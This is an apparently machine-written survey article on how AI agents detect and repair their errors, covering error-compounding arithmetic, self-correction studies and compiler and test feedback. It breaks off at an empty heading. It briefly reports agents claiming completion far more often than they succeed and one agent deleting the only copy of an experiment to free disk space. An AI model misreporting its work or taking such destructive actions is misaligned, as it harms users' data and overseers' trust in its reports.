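# External verification signals and error recovery in AI agents

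## Agent errors, outside checks and the arithmetic of recovery

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as editing a file or clicking a button. A program carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. The loop stops when the model signals that the task is finished or runs out of steps, time or money. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, distinguishes the agent from its *harness*, the software around the model that runs the tools, stores the memory and handles retries. An agent's *trajectory* is the record of everything it did and observed on one task.

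Agents now write software, operate desktop programs and analyse scientific data, and a single task can take hundreds of steps. Over that many steps, an agent is almost certain to make a mistake. The outcome then depends on whether it can recover. To do so, it needs a signal that its work has gone wrong, and it has to find the cause and fix it.

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) give a small coding example in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* The user wants a shell script that waits for a PostgreSQL database to start, then runs a given command. The agent reads the project's configuration and writes the script, including its own code to split the database's address into host, port and name. Before finishing, it tests an address that includes the port, and the database client returns an error because no database named "db:5432" exists. The name in the error shows that the agent's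 code used the host and port as the database name. The agent drops the manual parsing, reruns the script, sees that both the waiting loop and the final command work, and stops.

When an agent works on a screen, the evidence of an error is often less obvious. In an example from *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of errors and self-recovery, an agent that should fill in a departure field clicks the address bar instead. This is a valid action, so no error message appears. Only the next screenshot can reveal the mistake, by showing the cursor in the wrong box and the departure field still empty. An agent that overlooks this will type the city into the address bar and continue from there. The study defines an *error* as an incorrect state of the system that may lead to failure. By that definition, the wrong click is an error but not yet a failure, and one more click would fix it.

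### What makes a signal external

An *external verification signal* is evidence from outside the model's own inference about whether work is correct. Examples include a compiler error, a test result, a changed database record and the screenshot after a click. These signals depend on the state of the world, so they can contradict what the model expected. The agent's own report that it has finished is not an external signal. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites a set of 1,750 trajectories in which one model submitted work in 100% of its trials but solved the task in 44%, according to an outside check.

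A *verifier* is the program, proof checker, other model or person that produces the verdict, though usage varies. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) reserve the word for checks that are guaranteed to be sound and call the rest judges. They rank the signals, with formal verifiers highest and a model's assessment of itself lowest, and observe that demonstrated self-improvement is strongest where the signal ranks highest.

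A common design sends finished work to a second model call and asks for a critique. The second call has its own prompt, perhaps a reviewer's role, and its answer looks like an independent opinion. But if it reads only what the first call read, it adds no observation. Information theory has an inequality for this. Let W stand for whether the work is correct, X for the transcript, and C for a critique that the same model computes from X alone. Then

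I(W; C) ≤ I(W; X),

which means that the critique can carry no more information about correctness than the transcript already held. A hundred further calls would draw a hundred more samples from the same text and the same weights. If the first call went wrong by misreading the requirement, the later ones are apt to misread it too.

A critique can still help, because agents leave a lot of evidence unused. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the trajectory before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A second model call is useful when it points out this overlooked evidence, though the critique adds no evidence of its own.

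A different model reviewing the code may know a fact about some library that the first model lacks, but it still infers what the code would do and does not watch it run. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), ten models that reviewed finished implementations were right 53% of the time. A reviewer becomes a source of external evidence when it runs the program or queries the database, because the result is new information. Tests that the agent writes for itself are only partly external, because the code does run but the expected answer comes from the model that wrote it.

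### Detection, diagnosis, repair and re-checking

In the database example the agent did four separate things, and each needed something different to work with.

*Detection* requires an observation that would look different if the work were right, and a standard to compare it with. The error message supplied both, but the screenshot supplied only the observation, so the agent had to know that a departure field should contain a city. A mistake that no signal reveals is a *silent miss*, and the agent treats the work as done. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 trajectories in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught that mistake in only about one run in seven. In 84.1% of the failed coding and command-line runs, the last step looked correct on its own.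 *ASIWorld* (2026), which places agents in a simulated survival world, similarly reports that most agents eventually got past explicit errors, often after much trial and error, but struggled where no error prompted them.

*Diagnosis* requires the agent's own history as well as the verdict, because the step that caused the trouble may lie far back. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated from their main corpus, the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and the median distance from fault to symptom was 67% of the run. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) describes how an agent that works from screenshots has to reconstruct the cause from its later effects once the image showing the original mistake has dropped out of the context window (the text and images the model can read at one time). Even the full record may not be enough to find the cause. Rahman and colleagues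 gave whole trajectories to six frontier models, and the best of them found the first mistake in 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs.

*Repair* requires identifying the right cause, having the means to change the state, and having enough of the original left to restore. It also requires correcting the error's consequences. If a false belief has spread from a plan into the agent's notes and from there into three files, correcting one file leaves the belief in place, where it can do the same damage again. Wang and colleagues often saw agents notice that they were in a loop and change their next action, but keep the assumption behind it. The agents responded in 34 of the 95 runs, and no response removed the error completely. That count overstates the difficulty of repair because the sample contained only failures, so it would seldom have included a run in which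 the agent repaired its error.

*Re-checking* needs a fresh signal from the repaired state, because a test that passed before the edit is no evidence about the code after it. The new check should also cover behaviour that worked before the edit, since a fix can break it (a *regression*).

Luo and colleagues measure two of these steps. To determine whether a solution was wrong before the agent checked it, they replayed the agent's recorded commands in a clean environment, up to the point where it first had a complete solution, and ran the official grader there. The detection rate *d* is the share of wrong solutions in which the agent's own checks exposed an error, and the repair rate *r* is the share of those solutions that ended correct. Averaged over ten agents, *d* was 61% and *r* was 49%.

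### One chance to catch each error

Suppose that every step goes wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, and that one uncorrected error spoils the task. The probability of success over *n* steps is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

At e = 2% and n = 100, the chance of success is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. Even at e = 1%, it falls below one half after 69 steps.

Now let the agent detect a fraction *d* of its errors in time and repair a fraction *r* of those. It removes a share *dr* of all errors, so the remaining error rate per step is

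e(1 − dr),

and success over *n* steps is (1 − e(1 − dr))ⁿ. With d = 0.9 and r = 0.8, the error rate drops from 2% to 0.56%, and success over 100 steps rises from 13% to 57%.

Measured values can be far less favourable. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had coding agents extend a software feature in stages without telling them which stages had failed. The agents noticed an earlier failure in about 5% of the stages that followed one (d = 0.05), and repaired 34 of the 50 errors they noticed (r = 0.68). With these values, the formula gives a rise in success from 13% to 14%.

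| Detected in time (*d*) | Repaired once detected (*r*) | Remaining error per step | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.00% | 13% |
| 0.05 | 0.68 | 1.93% | 14% |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.90% | 15% |
| 0.61 | 0.49 | 1.40% | 24% |
| 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.78% | 46% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.56% | 57% |

The 2% is illustrative, and the measured rates describe whole stages or finished solutions, not single steps, so the table can rank the possibilities but cannot predict how a particular agent will perform. An agent that detects 5% of its errors gains almost nothing from perfect repair, while raising its detection to 90% without improving repair more than triples its success rate. This is because *d* and *r* affect success only through their product. An extra percentage point of detection raises that product by *r* points, and an extra point of repair raises it by *d* points, so improving whichever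 is smaller helps more. Even odds of success over 100 steps require a product of about 0.66, so an agent that detects fewer than two thirds of its errors cannot reach even odds, even with perfect repair.

Whether detection or repair is the weaker factor depends on the agent and the task. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) reports a case of weak detection, in which the coding agent Codex could fix nearly all the failures its own checks had missed. Codex wrote programs with built-in alarms, but some failed without raising one after the environment changed. When asked to revise these programs, without being told about the change, it repaired 69 of 77 silent failures in the video game Seaquest, all 37 in a task that scales computing services, and all 55 in a simulated world of apps. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* reports the opposite case, weak repair, in agents that operate a desktop. Runs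 in which the agent recognised an inherited error succeeded 15.6% of the time, against 12.2% for runs in which it did not, so better detection alone would have helped little.

### Repeated chances, and errors that last

The formula gives each error a single chance: the agent catches it in time or never does. Many errors offer more. A failing test fails again every time the agent runs the suite. A two-state model describes this situation. The work is either sound or broken; at each step sound work breaks with probability *e*, and broken work becomes sound again with probability *q*. If *s* is the probability that the work is sound now, then one step later it is

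s′ = (1 − e)s + q(1 − s).

The share stops changing when s′ = s, which gives

s = q / (e + q).

For e = 0.02 and q = 0.2, the work is sound at 0.2/0.22, or about 91%, of steps in the long run. Sound work lasts 1/e = 50 steps on average and broken work lasts 1/q = 5, so the work is sound for 50 of every 55 steps, which is also about 91%. If the work starts out sound, the probability that it is sound at a given step falls quickly towards 91%, because the gap is multiplied by 1 − e − q = 0.78 with every step.

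The length of a run then makes almost no difference. The error rate that left 13% of runs intact after 100 steps leaves 91% of them sound, whether after 100 steps or 10,000. Even a low *q* helps considerably. If the chance of recovery at every step is 0.034, the product of the two FeatureArc rates, the long-run share of sound work is 63%, compared with 14% when the agent had only one chance to recover from each error. It therefore matters a great deal whether evidence of a mistake keeps arriving. The agent gets such evidence when it reruns a test suite after every edit, but usually not when it has copied a wrong figure into its notes.

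Some errors never come back into reach. Either no signal will ever show them, or no later action can undo them. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Its benchmark scored the run as solved. Let *u* be the share of errors that are permanent in one of these ways. Each step then carries a probability of about *eu* of losing the task for good, and success decays roughly as

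(1 − eu)ⁿ,

however large *q* is. Take e = 0.02 again and let one error in ten be permanent. The formula gives 82% after 100 steps and 14% after 1,000. Recovery has stretched the time scale tenfold, from a half-life of about 34 steps to one of about 346, but the curve still falls towards zero.

The expression is approximate because it ignores work that is broken but still repairable when the task ends, and because work that is already broken cannot break again. Solving the full model with q = 0.2 for the repairable errors gives 76% and 15%. The single-chance formula is a special case that assumes any error the agent fails to catch and repair in time is permanent, so u = 1 − dr.

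Delay can raise *u*, because a wrong figure in a message is easy to correct only until the message is sent. Wang and colleagues model this effect in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, using three states and illustrative numbers. Clean work becomes contaminated with probability 3% per step, and contaminated work fails irreversibly with probability 5% per step. With no recovery, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. With a 25% chance of recovery at each contaminated step, about six in ten do. Since contaminated work eventually either fails or recovers, the share of errors that become permanent is 5/(5 + 25), or one sixth. Putting that into the decay formula gives (1 − 0.03/6)¹⁰⁰, or 61%, in line with their figure.

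### Which assumptions are doubtful

All this arithmetic rests on errors that strike independently, on rates that stay constant, and on repairs that do no harm.

Independence is the weakest of these. Rahman and colleagues measured how often a step was wrong after a correct step and after a wrong one. In software engineering, the rates were 3.0% and 40.4%. In their computer-use runs, which were command-line tasks, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. If errors were independent, the two rates in each pair would be equal.

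Clustering also leaves more runs free of mistakes, though the runs that go wrong go badly wrong. If the software-engineering figures held throughout a run, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong. If those errors were independent, 25% of runs would be free of mistakes at the average length of 28 steps. Clustered as they are, they leave 43% free of mistakes. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen and colleagues point to a simulated vending business where capable models made a profit in most runs, yet every model had some runs that collapsed into loops from which it rarely escaped. They call independent compounding a "useful null model", which seems right.

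The step figures also don't measure *q*. A correct step after a wrong one shows that the agent has stopped making new errors, but the old error may remain. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits models of this family to agents' logs and treats the results as meaningful only where statistical checks support the assumption that the next state depends on the current one alone.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed that agents run a roughly constant risk of failure per minute of the time a human would need for the task. On that model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. Ord called the evidence only suggestive and later withdrew the hypothesis. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he concludes that the risk falls as a task proceeds, so agents do better on long tasks than a constant rate implies.

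That conclusion is uncertain, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks have an error rate of 0.1% per step and the other half 5%. Overall success is 51% at 50 steps. A constant error rate across all tasks would then predict 26% at 100 steps, but the actual figure is 46%, because nearly all the hard tasks have failed by then and most of the easy ones have not. The risk appears to decline although it is constant within every task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes this argument precise and concludes that success rates across different tasks cannot distinguish the two explanations. Researchers can distinguish them by running the same task repeatedly.

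The value of *e* per minute of human work also depends on the kind of work. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models through 23,392 attempts at tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. From the shortest tasks to the longest, the average score for completed subtasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

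The assumption that repairs are harmless is also false, though its effect may be smaller. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents about each failed request in a chain of coding requests and allowed one repair, the share of chains in which a passing test later broke rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. If a repair attempt damages something else with probability *h*, the remaining error rate becomes e(1 − dr + dh), and repair reduces errors only if *r* exceeds *h*. With d = 0.9, r = 0.8 and h = 0.05, success over 100 steps falls from 57% to 52%. False alarms would lower it further, because the agent would try to repair correct work.

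All of these assume that work is either sound or broken at any given moment. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of the runs that failed their task. In those runs the failure built up gradually, so it is hard to say what *e* would measure.

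## What models can correct without outside evidence

An agent can still reread and revise its work without a compiler, test or new screenshot. Revision without new evidence is called *intrinsic self-correction*. Most experiments on it use single questions with known answers, so it is easy to count how many wrong answers the model corrects and how many right answers it changes to wrong ones.

Both counts matter. Suppose that a share *a* of first answers is right, and that revision fixes a share *f* of the wrong ones and breaks a share *b* of the right ones. The change in accuracy, as Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes it in slightly different notation, is

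(1 − a)f − ab.

A model that is right 90% of the time gives nine right answers for every wrong one. Revision therefore improves its accuracy only if the fraction of wrong answers it corrects (*f*) is more than nine times the fraction of right answers it makes wrong (*b*).

### Self-review in 2023

Early papers on self-correction reported large gains, including about 7 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and about 15 on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated the procedure on both and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The model answered, reviewed its answer for problems, and used the review to answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the model decided whether to keep its answer. In the other, as in the earlier papers, the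 experimenters stopped the loop as soon as the model's answer matched the correct one.

| Model | Task | First answer | After two self-reviews | Loop stopped by the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
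| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | 36.5% | – |
| Llama-2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 36.5% | – |

GPT-4-Turbo also lost about a point on the two tasks it was tested on. The models other than GPT-3.5 answered only 100 or 200 questions per task, so the smallest differences amount to two or three answers, but all the differences are losses.

Stopping at the correct answer sets *b* to zero. Right answers are not reviewed again, so accuracy cannot fall, even if the review is worthless. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a program that replaced each wrong answer with a random guess among the options not yet tried would fix half of the wrong answers in two tries. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table. It would raise GPT-4's to 91.0%, higher than the 85.5% GPT-4 reached by reviewing its own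 answers.

Huang and colleagues also found that a weak first prompt can make self-correction look more effective than it is. An earlier paper had reported that self-correction raised scores from 44% to 67% on a task of writing text with a given set of words, but the model got fuller requirements in the review prompt than in the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put those requirements into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before self-correction and 75.1% after it.

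### Finding a mistake and fixing it

Huang and colleagues attribute the models' changes to right answers to poor judgement of correctness. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested that explanation by examining whether models can find mistakes separately from whether they can fix them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words or tracking shuffled objects, and marked the first wrong step in each, if there was one. On the four puzzle types that people annotated, the annotators agreed almost perfectly. The best model, GPT-4, correctly located the first mistake or reported that there was none in 52.9% of cases.

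For the repair test, Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 which step was wrong. The model discarded that step, sampled a different one in its place and continued from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. Replacing a random step in the same way corrected between 5% and 22%.

Giving models the location of the mistake therefore helped a great deal, though most wrong answers stayed wrong. The label also showed whether there was a mistake at all, so it supplied both detection and diagnosis. Asking models to check more carefully did not replace the label. As the prompts moved from asking for one verdict on the whole solution to asking for reasoning about every step, models more often reported mistakes in solutions that had none.

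A model's own guess at where an error lies can make correction worse. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction (2026)*, three models each corrected fewer errors with model-generated location hints than without hints. *LLMs cannot spot math errors (2025)* reports that models struggled to locate mistakes even when given a reference solution. Locating errors is difficult partly because a wrong step can fit everything before it and conflict only with what comes later, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*. A checker that reads forward and stops at the first step it rejects will then flag a consequence of the mistake instead of the mistake itself.

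### The conditions for success

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the literature up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found the same faults in many studies that reported successful self-correction. Some studies used the correct answers during the correction process. Others began with weak first answers, which would have been better if the model had been given a better prompt or the search tool it could use only during revision. They found no major study in which a model, tested under fair conditions, improved its answers on general tasks through prompting alone.

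Research has identified three conditions under which self-correction works. The first is reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program. The second is fine-tuning on a large set of corrections, often more than 100,000 examples. The third is a task where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, in which case prompting alone can suffice. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check its list by asking about each name separately. In the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24, checking an answer takes one line of arithmetic.

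Kamoi and colleagues also ask whether self-correction beats other uses of the same computing time. Huang and colleagues had compared it with majority voting on GSM8K. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised one another's answers scored 83.0% after nine responses in total, while taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

### What newer models fix and spoil

Two studies from 2026 count the wrong answers newer models fix and the right answers they spoil, and the results support the survey's condition about easy checking. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on logic problems, hard reasoning questions and word games in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* Zhang tested 29 open-weight models on GSM8K, on BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and on Corr2Cause (inferring causes from correlations). The table gives the two rates for contrasting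 cases.

| Study | Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stav and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, satisfiability | 75.6% | 73% | 0% | +17.9 |
| Stav and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, satisfiability | 60.7% | 57% | 1% | +22.2 |
| Stav and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | +2.5 |
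| Stav and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | +1.2 |
| Zhang | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35% | 19% | +25.5 |
| Zhang | Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35% | 5% | −1.1 |
| Zhang | Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 27% | 3% | −0.3 |

A satisfiability problem asks for true or false values that make every clause of a logical formula hold. Finding these values can be very hard, but checking a proposed solution only requires reading through the clauses. Revision improved all five models' results on this task and almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. Across the subtasks of a reasoning benchmark, Stav and colleagues also found that revision helped more where answers were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65), though language models rated how easy the answers were to check.

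On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its score still rose by 2.5 points because it had so few right answers to lose. Its score would have risen by the same amount if it had ignored its first answer to each question and drawn a new one with a 13.5% chance of being right, so it could have made this gain without recognising its mistakes.

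The two Llama models in the table fixed the same share of their wrong answers. The larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but it still lost accuracy because it started at 89% and had far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. The smaller model gained accuracy, probably in large part because its first attempts were weak. Only 17.4% of its first answers on GSM8K were right, while Llama-2, an older but larger model, scored 62% in Huang and colleagues' tests.

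Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of Zhang's 82 combinations of model and task. Eleven models also revised the same BoolQ answers under five different instructions. Average accuracy fell under all five, least with a neutral request and more with instructions that pushed the model to change its answer.

Revising selectively can help. Zhang trained small classifiers to predict from the first answer alone whether revision would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, however, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and the classifier prevented all of that gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory because some of the classifiers may not have been evaluated on fresh test data.

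### Training models to correct themselves

Models can also learn to revise their answers. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first tried fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of correct revisions, with little success. The model learned either to fix the mistakes in the examples, which differed from the ones it made after fine-tuning, or to leave its first answer unchanged.

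Their method, SCoRe, has the model practise on its own mistakes. In the first stage it earns a reward for a right second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. Without this penalty, the model tends to put all its effort into the first answer and repeat it. In the second stage both answers earn rewards, and the second also receives a bonus of

α(r₂ − r₁),

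where *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Fixing a wrong answer earns an extra α, and spoiling a right one costs α.

On the competition problems of the MATH benchmark, revision lowered the original model's accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%. After training, revision raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%, mostly because the model changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones. The share of all problems spoiled in this way fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share fixed by revision rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, training a different Gemini model raised the share fixed from 7.9% to 15.2%, though the model saw no test results while revising. Correct answers and tests supplied the rewards during training, so outside evidence shaped the behaviour even though the trained model revises without it.

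Later methods such as S2R and ReVISE also train models to check their own work. However, *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation (2026)* notes that refinement made outputs worse under some conditions in the ReVISE experiments.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, now do much of their correcting inside that chain. They try a step, write something like "Wait", and go back. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) studied where this habit comes from by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, then measuring how often the model still reached the right result. For fourteen models without reasoning training, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own text than when it was in the user's message.

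Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of this gap. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of errors in its own text. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%, about the same as with reasoning on (84.3%). Tsui traces the difference to training data. The typical example in ordinary fine-tuning sets contains no words like "Wait", while the typical example in two large sets written by reasoning models contains between 30 and 170. Fine-tuning one small model on about 5,300 such examples closed 76% of the gap.

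An extra review has fewer errors left to find after a long chain of thought. On GSM8K, Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 31 correct ones to wrong, although many of its chains hit a length limit first. *More Yap Less Meaning (2026)* finds that in small models, longer self-correction is associated with lower accuracy beyond some point.

### Do author and reviewer share blind spots?

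The usual argument against self-review is that a reviewer with the same knowledge as the author will miss the same errors. If a model wrongly believes that a library function changes a list in place, it will write code with that bug and then approve it. A model judge that shares the belief and only reads the agent's transcript would approve it too.

Models can correct some of their errors without outside evidence, but not others. Majority voting roughly shows how many fall into each group. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 got 23.3% of single answers wrong, and voting over nine answers cut this to 11.8%. About half of the error rate therefore came from slips that the model would usually not repeat, which rechecking has a fair chance of catching. In most of the remaining cases, the wrong answer was the model's most common one, so asking again would tend to confirm it.

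Tsui's results fit this division. His injected errors were often ones that the model would rarely make itself, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and models readily corrected them when they appeared in a user's message. He then collected mistakes that models had actually made and failed to correct, and showed them to the same models as someone else's work. Even then, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share they had the knowledge to catch, since a model may overlook an error for reasons other than missing knowledge.

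*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* found that its most accurate model, from DeepSeek, corrected the smallest share of its own mistakes, 17%. The paper proposes that as models improve, they may make fewer slips, so a larger share of their remaining errors are stubborn ones. But the DeepSeek model made only 30 mistakes, so the 17% represents about five corrections.

The satisfiability results are the clearest exception. Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed 73% of its wrong solutions, even though it had no more information when it checked them than when it wrote them. Checking clauses is a different computation from searching for a solution, so a mistake in the search won't necessarily recur in the check. The model needs no outside evidence because the formula and the proposed solution determine whether the solution is correct. The only limit is how well the model can compute.

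### Simulating a program instead of running it

A short program's text and input also fully determine its behaviour, so a capable model could in principle predict a test result without running the program. *QualityFlow* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a program-writing system based on this idea. Claude 3.5 Sonnet works through a program line by line on a test input, derives the return value and compares it with the expected value. If any test appears to fail, the system keeps working on the program.

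On MBPP, a benchmark of 500 small Python problems, Sonnet's first attempts included 95 wrong programs. When Sonnet simulated each program's execution step by step, it rejected 91 of these, along with about 30 of the 405 correct programs. When it had to say only whether a program was correct, it rejected 12 of the 95. Simulating execution thus made Sonnet much better at catching wrong programs, with no new evidence about how they ran.

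On HumanEval, where Hu and colleagues could compare simulation with real execution, the full system solved 97.6% of the 164 problems with simulated checks and 98.8% with a Python interpreter. This two-problem difference understates how much worse simulation was at finding errors, because 157 of the first programs were already correct. Simulation caught three of the seven wrong programs, and the interpreter caught all seven. Simulation also rejected seven correct programs, so its verdicts were right 93.3% of the time. Approving every program would have been right 95.7% of the time.

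In *Code as Agent Harness*, a survey of agents that work through code, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) discuss QualityFlow alongside an earlier system in which a model playing the tester did nearly as well as a real compiler, and ask when execution is necessary at all. The simplicity of the benchmark explains much of the HumanEval result, because few errors were left to catch. Simplicity doesn't explain away the 91 rejections on MBPP, but it limits what we can conclude from them. The MBPP programs were short and self-contained, and the benchmark supplied the tests and their expected outputs. The same tests decided the final score. On a version of MBPP with additional tests, the whole QualityFlow system improved on a single attempt by 1.6 points, compared with 13.2 on the original.

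The supplied outputs are outside evidence about what the program should do, and the model did much worse without them. When Sonnet wrote its own tests for the harder MBPP problems, 62% of the tests that its program failed were wrong.

Agents usually work on larger programs, where the outcome depends on much that they have not read. A model that simulates the code still cannot determine what is in a configuration file it never opened, or what a library's maintainers changed after the model's training ended.

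## How compilers, linters and tests drive repair in coding agents

A coding agent can run a large program and read the result instead of having to simulate it. Compilers and linters check the code without running it, so they can reveal many mistakes earlier. These signals differ in which errors they detect and how precisely they locate the fault, so the model has far more to work out with some than with others.

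### What each signal detects

An example function, `encrypt`, should replace each letter with the one four places later in the alphabet, so that "hi" becomes "lm". An agent writing it could encounter any of the six signals below. A *traceback* lists the function calls that led to a failing line. An *assertion* is a statement in a test that requires a result to equal a given value. A *fuzzer* is a tool that runs a program on many random inputs.

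| Signal | What it detects | How closely it locates the fault | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | Text that is not a valid program, such as a missing bracket | The line where the parser got stuck, at or soon after the mistake | Anything about what the program does |
| Type error | Values of the wrong kind, such as a number added to a piece of text | The expression where the types clash, though the real mistake may be in a declaration elsewhere | A wrong value of the right type |
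| Exception with traceback | An operation that fails while the program runs | The failing line and the calls that led to it, though the bad value may have arisen earlier | Code that did not run, and wrong results that cause no exception |
| Failing assertion | A result that differs from the expected one | The test and the two values, but usually no line in the program | Behaviour that no test covers |
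| Crashing input from a fuzzer | Inputs, often ones nobody thought of, that crash or hang the program | The exact input and the place of the crash | Wrong output without a crash |
| Comparison with a trusted program | Any difference in output, on any input | The input on which the two differ, but usually no line | Faults that both programs share |

Fu and colleagues arrange such checks by when an agent can use them. Parsers, type checkers and linters (tools that scan source code for likely mistakes) work before the program runs, while runtime errors, tests and fuzzing require running it. The order in the table also reflects how much each check depends on the program's purpose. A parser and a type checker apply only the rules of the language, so both would accept a version of `encrypt` that moves letters by 12 places instead of 4. An assertion rejects that version because the person who wrote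 the test knew the answer should be "lm".

Checks that depend more on what the program is meant to do tend to locate faults less precisely. A syntax error leaves little to diagnose, but a failing assertion may leave the agent with the whole program to search. Type checking has the advantage of covering every path through the program, including error-handling code that may run once a year, while exceptions and tests cover only the code that ran.

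Compilers report invalid code as errors and legal but suspicious code as warnings, as The LLVM Project Blog's *Amazing feats of Clang Error Recovery* (2010) explains. An agent that treats every warning as a mistake will therefore sometimes change correct code.

A fuzzer on its own can detect only crashes and hangs. If researchers also run a trusted program on each random input, they can compare the outputs to find wrong answers. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong machine code for others. Compiler results can therefore mislead an agent, although with a mature compiler the error is much more likely to be in the agent's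 own code.

### One bug through the loop

Suppose the project already contains a function, `read_archive`, that uses a shared constant, `SHIFT = 12`, to decode old files in which every letter was shifted 12 places. The agent writes `encrypt` using the same constant and runs the new test, which fails because `encrypt` returns "tu" instead of "lm". The code parses, the types match and nothing crashes, so none of the first three signals in the table would appear.

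The agent now needs a hypothesis that explains both values. The letters "t" and "u" come eight places after "l" and "m" respectively. An error in wrapping from "z" to "a" would have affected only letters near the end of the alphabet. A constant error of eight suggests that the code shifts letters by 12 instead of 4. The agent finds `SHIFT`, changes it to 4 and reruns the test, which passes.

It then runs the whole suite as a regression check, and a different test fails. `read_archive` should turn "tu" into "hi" but now returns "pq". The agent had correctly explained the original wrong output but made the change in the wrong place, since `encrypt` and `read_archive` both depend on `SHIFT`. It restores `SHIFT` to 12, gives `encrypt` its own constant, and reruns every test because the code has changed since the earlier pass. This time all the tests pass.

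The one remaining fault is that the function shifts spaces as well as letters. It counts each character's distance from "a", adds four and wraps round after 26, so "hi you" becomes "lmrcsy". No test contains a space, so the agent finishes without detecting the fault.

### Early repair loops

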